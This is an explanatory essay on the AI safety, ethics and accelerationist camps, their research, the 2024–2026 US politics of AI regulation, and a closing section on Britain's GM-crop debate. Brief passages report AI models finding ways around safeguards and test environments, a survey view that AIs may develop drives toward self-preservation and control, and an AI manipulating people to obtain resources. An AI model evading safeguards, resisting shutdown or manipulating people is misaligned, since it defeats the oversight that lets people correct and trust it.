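In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Much of the research in AI ethics likewise tests systems already in use to measure whom they fail. The field's researchers come from computer science, law and the social sciences, and their main meeting is the conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which also began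 in 2018.

Their institutions were universities, foundations and, for a time, technology companies. In December 2020 Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She said Google had fired her, and the company said she had resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn and colleagues, 2023) collected complaints from both sides but did not include interviews. It found that such dismissals still cause resentment, partly because some of the same companies now invest heavily in the safety camp's research.

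The AI ethics camp asks whose goals a system serves. Even if engineers solved the problem that worries Yudkowsky and every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, a government could still use AI to track dissidents, and an employer could use it to reject disabled applicants. These harms are already happening, they fall mostly on people with little power, and researchers can measure them. Familiar remedies include audits, legal liability, and a say for the people affected. On this view, talk of AI as a rebellious agent is speculative and also draws attention away from the people and companies who chose to build and sell it.

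Jecker and colleagues add that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction by AI. They quote Yudkowsky himself, who wrote that no actuarial statistics exist for it. But in the same passage Yudkowsky says that no precise model can rule it out, so the uncertainty weakens confident dismissal as much as confident alarm.

Engineers have a different complaint, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but rarely tell a programmer what to change. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. It is a fair criticism of some AI ethics writing, but hardly of *Gender Shades*, which gave three companies error rates to reduce.

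### Accelerationism

In May 2022, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos wrote, "Introducing effective accelerationism." Several readers asked what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The short form, "e/acc", mocks effective altruists for calling themselves "EAs". In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled that the founders used to meet online to talk about the meaning of life, "started ripping on EAs and AI safety", and "bonded over that". The founders were therefore united by their opposition to these groups before they had a programme of their own.

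In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the programme in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starting from physics. They hold that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings, and that technological civilisation continues this process. Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic to build AI hardware. The company's name echoes that of the older extropian movement. A supporter writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* thinks e/acc is really about everything people used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists.

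The physics is the weakest part. Even if matter does tend towards capturing more energy, that is no reason to help it along.

Marc Andreessen supplied a better argument, along with money and fame. He runs Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and in October 2023 he published a 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to Business Insider's *Slowing down on AI will cause preventable deaths* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die because someone had prevented the AI that could have saved them was "a form of murder".

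The word "murder" is absurd, but delaying AI could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will one day prevent 1% of those deaths, and a six-month pause postpones that day by six months, about 300,000 more people will die because of the pause. Those deaths will not make the news. Regulators tend to ignore such deaths because people blame them much more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

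By the same arithmetic, with about 8 billion people alive, a pause that reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 27,000 would save as many lives on average as it lost. Anyone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point should want one. Accelerationists must therefore argue that a pause would achieve almost nothing, or would make matters worse by letting less careful developers take the lead. They also tend to trust competition more than regulators to keep AI useful and to stop any one company from controlling it.

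### The letters and the boardroom

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Over 30,000 people signed, including Musk. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Yudkowsky wanted much more than a pause, and wrote in *Time* that enforcing a ban might mean destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike.

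The letter's drafters had tried to include the AI ethics camp. Their first footnote cited the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Within days Gebru and her co-authors replied that the letter ignored the actual harms of AI and fed the hype about it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published a shorter, one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", in the same class as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters endorsed the same wording, though they could do so without giving anything up.

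Critics responded quickly. A *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Hinton had said he considered takeover by a smarter intelligence a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now". Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres cut that qualification when they later quoted Hinton.

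People disagreed about which camps were allied. In a public debate in Toronto that June, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a critic of AI regulation, argued alongside the AI ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell that AI posed no existential threat. Their opponents were Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Häggström would prefer safety and ethics to unite against the accelerationists, since both want companies to take more care. Torres thinks safety and accelerationism should be grouped together. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the family of movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they believe produced both camps, and they trace that family back to eugenics.

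The camps' shared origins are a poor guide to what people want now. 404 Media reported that Andreessen's manifesto listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemy ideas, so he, at least, considered both camps his opponents. Yet Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critics of extinction talk, argue that his political connections helped move the existential risk agenda into the centre of American policy, which is close to the opposite of what he was asking for.

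On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had a duty to humanity and none to investors. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who led the company's research on controlling superhuman AI and had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

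Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and many accelerationists treated the episode as proof that the movement would wreck a company over imaginary dangers. Many in the safety camp concluded instead that a board with a legal duty to put safety first could not survive opposition from a valuable company's staff and investors.

There is little evidence that safety caused the dismissal. The interim chief executive denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate blamed a breakdown of trust. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the directors, including about the company's safety procedures. So safety was part of the dispute, but the directors' main complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them.

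By then the labels had stuck, and accelerationists called their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* points out that "AI safety" used to cover practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), published after the head of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI had resigned in public, compared the term to "election integrity", which everybody supports but people define differently.

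### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The AI ethics camp's complaint does not depend on extinction being impossible. Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a Google vice-president) and two other researchers made it at length in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the one-sentence statement. They think extinction by a rogue AI is possible but very unlikely, because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligence would presumably notice this and look after us. It could do without us only after the mines, factories and shipping were automated, and each step would give people time to react.

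Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. We spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because other problems are more pressing. They also argue that rules written to prevent extinction might do harm. Banning companies from publishing their models would make sense if a rogue AI were the main danger, but it could make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

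The safety camp replies that a machine that can talk to people and pay them does not need robots, and that warning signs help only if competing companies agree to stop when they see them. Richards and colleagues considered the possibility that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They proposed training the public to resist manipulation, as we train people to spot phishing emails, though phishing still often works.

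The part about attention is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström points out that worry about extinction might increase it. If that worry makes politicians pay attention to AI at all, some of that attention may go to bias.

Critics also accuse AI companies of talking about extinction out of self-interest. Thorburn and colleagues list ways in which companies gain from such talk: it makes their products sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and helps them shape regulation. These gains are plausible, but the talk is not simply good for business, since some of the industry's most prominent investors don't welcome it. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* reports that OpenAI's top investors consider the fears of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, misplaced.

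Several researchers have looked for the effect. Häggström cites a review by Grunewald (2023), who tracked signs of interest in AI ethics and found that it rose substantially after the open letters, though ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI generally that year. In an experiment the same year, Friedrich found that people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

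Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI catastrophe, all about AI's present harms or all about its benefits. The rest saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

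The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for Hoes and Gilardi's many comparisons. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

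This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make members of the public stop caring about bias. But participants read only five headlines, which is little compared with years of coverage, and they answered straight away. The critics were also mostly worried about ministers, regulators and funders, whom no experiment has tested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

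The evidence that talk of extinction distracts institutions from nearer dangers is mostly anecdotal. Bareis and colleagues offer several examples, including a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the "risk of extinction" warning, and a Californian bill, co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety, that dealt with models that did not yet exist. But the governor vetoed that bill, and the warning evidently did not stop the European Union from passing its AI Act in 2024, with detailed rules about software that screens job applicants. A committee of the British House of Lords largely accepted the distraction claim. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from nearer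 dangers, but conceded that it could not rule out catastrophe.

Comparing what governments and foundations spent on each subject before and after 2023 could settle more of this. But even proof that money had moved would not show that the move was wrong, because that depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the camps disagree about.

### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those containing at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author from their papers. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

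They report that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field, compared with about 50% if authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The gap is large, but smaller than it looks, because 51% of these authors were "mixed" when counted strictly. This means that their papers used keywords from both lists, though perhaps only one word from each. Under these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper, so the 83.1% seems to come from placing each author on the side they leaned towards.

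The method also creates some of the separation. It labels authors using the same papers that link them, so two people who always publish together will always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this effect, so the comparison makes the divide look more surprising than it is.

In the study's results, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two fields. This is another finding that the summary misreports, as 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of the connections. With shuffled labels, the figure was 86.4%. A few prolific people hold together almost any network of co-authors, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. It is more informative that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the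 labels were random, which is a real but modest gap. The study also leaves out blogs and unpublished papers, where much of the safety camp's argument takes place.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of experts' beliefs about AI risk, where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

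The answers formed two clusters. People who thought AIs would remain tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could switch them off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters are groups of statements, and not every respondent fitted one of them. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

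Field also asked about the safety camp's vocabulary. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field summarises this as 21% having "heard of" it, which overstates how unfamiliar the term was. Those who knew the term were a little less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the link is weak (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers). It could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason than sceptics to read about instrumental convergence.

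Field tested whether reading changes minds. Participants read one of four texts, including a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI and a magazine article that did not mention extinction, and then rated the statements again. Their answers barely changed, whichever text they read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply have not heard the arguments, because just 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each text. The sample is another reason for caution, since nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and most of the safety researchers who did had come through the same Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

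Neither study covers accelerationists as a group. Field's respondents could say that we should develop AI as fast as possible, but an engineer can want that without having heard of e/acc. Neither study can show what caused the split, because Roytburg and Miller's records begin in 2020, when the two communities already existed, and Field surveyed people only once. Different beliefs about what AI is, different funding sources, dislike or different manners could each have produced the same results. For example, Thorburn and colleagues heard of safety people who went to ethics conferences and asked researchers there why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. The safety people probably thought this was a normal way to start a conversation, but the researchers felt interrogated.

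The three camps no longer include everyone in the debate. In June 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists" to the interviewer Qureshi as people who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They have protested and voted against data centres in the United States, and a few people have turned to violence, throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house and shooting at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Meanwhile, some AI company leaders have called for the industry to slow down.

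## AI risk in American politics, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 the dispute between the AI camps had reached American lawmakers. So far, the two main parties have only partly repeated what happened over climate change, when each adopted a camp and its voters followed. AI companies have spent tens of millions of dollars opposing one another in elections, while most voters in both parties want more regulation than there is now.

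### Two fights over state laws

The first big fight was among Democrats. In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill was meant to prevent disasters causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September.

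Like accelerationists, Newsom worried that the bill would stifle innovation. He also objected that it judged models by their size and cost, not by whether they were used for risky decisions, which is close to the AI ethics camp's complaint about laws written with extinction in mind. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

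In 2025 the AI industry's Republican allies in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate's version, a state that passed such a law would lose access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Opponents included state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

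There was less agreement than that margin suggests. The House had already passed the bill with a moratorium in it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the idea in the Senate, voted to remove it only after a compromise over its terms had collapsed. In December Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, gave up on a second attempt to pass the measure, this time as part of the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

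The White House also pressured individual Republicans. It urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia refused, attacked the industry's election spending in his campaign for the state Senate, and won.

### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs in AI, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife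 Anna gave another $25 million.

Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state laws.

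The split between the accelerationist and safety camps had therefore become a contest between two sets of donors. Both networks backed Democrats and Republicans, so neither was trying to make AI a partisan issue. A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, leaned Democratic. Two Democratic operatives formed it in June 2026 with backing from union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

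The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Matt Sledge of The Intercept analysed federal spending records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and counted $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Bores. Rogelberg, who also counted other safety groups, put spending on Bores at $27 million, with $19 million for him and $8 million against.

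Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote and then told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin thinks the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Safety groups also spent more than twice as much on Bores as their rivals spent against him, so his rise may owe as much to their advertising as to the backlash. Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

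After the industry spent $8 million to help defeat Bores, a supporter of regulation, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted national rules with "strong and smart guardrails". Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on new data centres, so he was arguably worse for the industry. Encode AI reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network might have done better to support Bores.

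Elsewhere both networks mostly backed favourites, so their winning records are weak evidence of influence. CNBC counted 25 primary winners among Leading the Future's 28 candidates, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. In Florida both networks spent money to help the same candidate for governor, the Republican Byron Donalds. Public First praised his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws, while Leading the Future, which wants to override them, funded a committee that supported him, according to KERA News (2026).

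The networks spent much less on the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and Public First $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had discovered how unpopular it was. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC was helping. This supports the observers' view, but the Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result.

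### The midterm results

On 3 November Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. Leading the Future had spent heavily in one competitive race, with $4.8 million for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

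Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, drew the same conclusion in its statement *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). On the other side, Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future could still point to the many winners it had backed, though most of its general-election spending went to safe seats.

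The simplest explanation for the defeats of the industry's candidates is a national swing against the Republican party, rather than a backlash against the industry. Most of the Republicans whom Public First backed in close races also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a primary in an Alabama district that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour, and that Marques then lost to a Democrat.

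Writers who want stronger AI laws were more cautious than the campaign groups about AI's effect on the vote. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) argued that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures, but expected the new Congress to be much more likely to pass strong AI legislation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters named government corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. In an earlier survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than that of any other issue.

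The campaign was also more about data centres than dangerous AI, and candidates of both parties opposed the centres. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, a close ally of Trump, ran advertisements attacking his opponent as "data center David Crowley". In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Voters can oppose data centres because of electricity bills or water supply without having any view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

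### What voters in each party think

Polls show more directly whether the public has split. The main surveys are from the Pew Research Center, reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025); Eichen and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts; and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The table gives the share of each party that chose the answer shown.

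| Survey | Date and sample | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | March 2025, 3,605 adults | Trust the US "a lot or some" to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, national sample | The government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, national sample | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% |
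| Anderson and Bishop | June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 citizens | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |

Pew's figures for concern were nearly identical for Republicans and Democrats because two opposite trends happened to cross. Republican concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%. If both trends continued, Democrats would soon be clearly more worried than Republicans.

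Trust in American regulation of AI probably depends on who is in office. Two months after Trump returned to the presidency, Pew found that Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI less than Republicans did, but trusted the European Union more (54% to 33%). In a newer Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats were still more sceptical than Republicans, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.

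Both parties favor more AI regulation, but to different degrees. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reported that Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little "in roughly equal measure", although the Annenberg figures differ by 24 points. Eichen and colleagues wrote that the parties were "of one mind", despite a gap of 12 points. They found that party had no significant effect after adjusting for income, age, ideology and other characteristics. But party and ideology overlap so much that this adjustment removes much of the difference between the parties. We can't tell whether the gap grew between the two surveys, because answering "too little" partly reflects people's opinion of the current government, and Democrats have other reasons to rate that government poorly.

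The Annenberg survey also found that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the issues the survey covered. In both parties, 22% thought the two would have done about the same, compared with 6 or 7% on immigration. Many voters have evidently not yet connected AI policy with a party.

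Americans have begun to connect AI companies with a political party. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible companies in America. In 2024 OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and in 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reports. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of only 1 point.

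Republicans and Democrats can increasingly disagree about AI companies while still agreeing about regulation, because people's opinion of a company is separate from the policies they want. A Republican may think better of OpenAI because the president has embraced the industry, and a Democrat may think worse of it for the same reason, yet both may want the government to supervise it. Affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing party, is similarly distinct from disagreement about policy.

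People also agree on regulation more easily when nobody specifies what it would do. Those who say there is "too little" may want a limit on data centres, protection for workers or a government veto over dangerous training runs. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans, so the two groups might support different bills. Of all respondents, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states. That is part of what Leading the Future is asking for, although a voter can want federal leadership without wanting to cancel state laws.

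The disagreement among insiders over whether AI could be catastrophic has not become a partisan one. Republicans and Democrats differed by 7 points on whether AI threatens the future of humanity, a small gap by American standards, and a majority of Republicans thought it did. Voters probably hold these views loosely, since the same voters ranked AI far down their list of issues. A party leader who took a firm position could still divide them.

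### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He promised independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic's systems, much like an employee's. Within hours Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to support an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay that proposes a global citizens' assembly on the question.

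President Trump at first dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, calling them a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

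In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was bending regulation to serve itself, for example through rules that burden smaller rivals. AI ethics researchers made a similar accusation in 2023, when AI companies first warned about extinction. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. But the power to block training would mainly affect companies like Anthropic, so any advantage they gained would come with a serious restriction on their own work.

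These events could mean that the camps are loosening. OpenAI's president had helped fund the campaign against Bores, yet by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was supporting stronger state safety rules and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, Encode AI reports. Landemore describes months of growing concern after AI models began finding ways around safeguards and test environments. If such evidence changed the minds of rival companies' leaders, the camps are less entrenched than they seemed.

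Alternatively, alliances may be shifting while beliefs stay the same, which fits the record better. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Altman and Amodei signed that year's one-sentence statement about extinction. They could agree with one another in September 2026 without changing their minds about the danger. They had become more willing to accept rules publicly, and they had many other reasons for that, including hostile voters, failed election spending and the prospect of a Democratic Congress.

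Landemore gives another reason why people's actions can change when their beliefs have not. She compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for the hare. A company that thinks a shared slowdown would be best may race for years, then call for restraint once its rivals seem willing, without its leaders changing their estimate of the danger.

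Trump is the most likely example of a real change of mind, since he went from saying "hoax" to accepting guardrails in less than two months. But a politician can accept a popular policy without believing the argument for it, and the November elections had made it clear that regulation was popular. His statement of 19 November suggests that his position did not change much. Sacks, who makes a standard accelerationist objection, does not seem to have changed his position at all.

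Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a debate within the safety camp over whether advocates should persuade AI developers to stop advancing their models or help the developers they consider most responsible stay ahead. Both sides think AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether to trust a company like Anthropic.

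## Genetically modified crops in Britain and the 2003 public debate

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added in a laboratory, often from another species. British shoppers bought GM food calmly in the mid-1990s but turned against it within about three years. In 2003 the government organised a national debate called "GM Nation?" to find out what the public would accept. Most participants were hostile to GM crops, but a survey of a representative sample that summer found much more mixed feelings.

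### How the dispute hardened

In 1994 the lay panel at Britain's first national consensus conference gave plant biotechnology qualified support. GM tomato paste and GM cheese then reached the shops with little controversy, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The tomato paste was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well.

In March 1996, after years of telling the public that British beef was safe, ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but the same ministry and the same kind of expert committee vouched for the safety of both the crops and beef. *The origins of the debate*, the opening chapter of a book by the evaluators of GM Nation?, singles out BSE among several official and corporate failures that seem to have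 shaped attitudes.

Later in 1996 American exporters began shipping GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya. Soya goes into a large share of processed food and these shipments were unlabelled, so shoppers lost the choice between GM and ordinary food that they had with the tomato paste.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed his experimental GM potatoes had grown poorly and suffered immune damage. He had not yet published the work. The institute suspended him within days, ending his career there. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the data in 1999 and concluded that the experiments were too flawed to show whether the potatoes were harmful. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published part of the work that autumn anyway. The Royal Society's criticisms were sound, since the groups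 of rats were small and their diets differed in more than the added gene. But people who already distrusted the authorities had seen a scientist lose his job after reporting a danger, and another official body's verdict was unlikely to reassure them.

Newspapers took up the phrase "Frankenstein food". Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco followed in 1999. The decision was easy because herbicide-tolerant soya saved farmers trouble but gave shoppers no benefit they could notice, so supermarkets risked losing customers only if they kept it.

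Campaigners also attacked the crops themselves. In July 1999 Lord Melchett, a farmer and the director of Greenpeace in Britain, led a group into a Norfolk field to cut down a trial plot of GM maize. The police arrested 28 people, who argued in court that they had been protecting neighbouring land from GM pollen. In 2000 a jury acquitted them of criminal damage.

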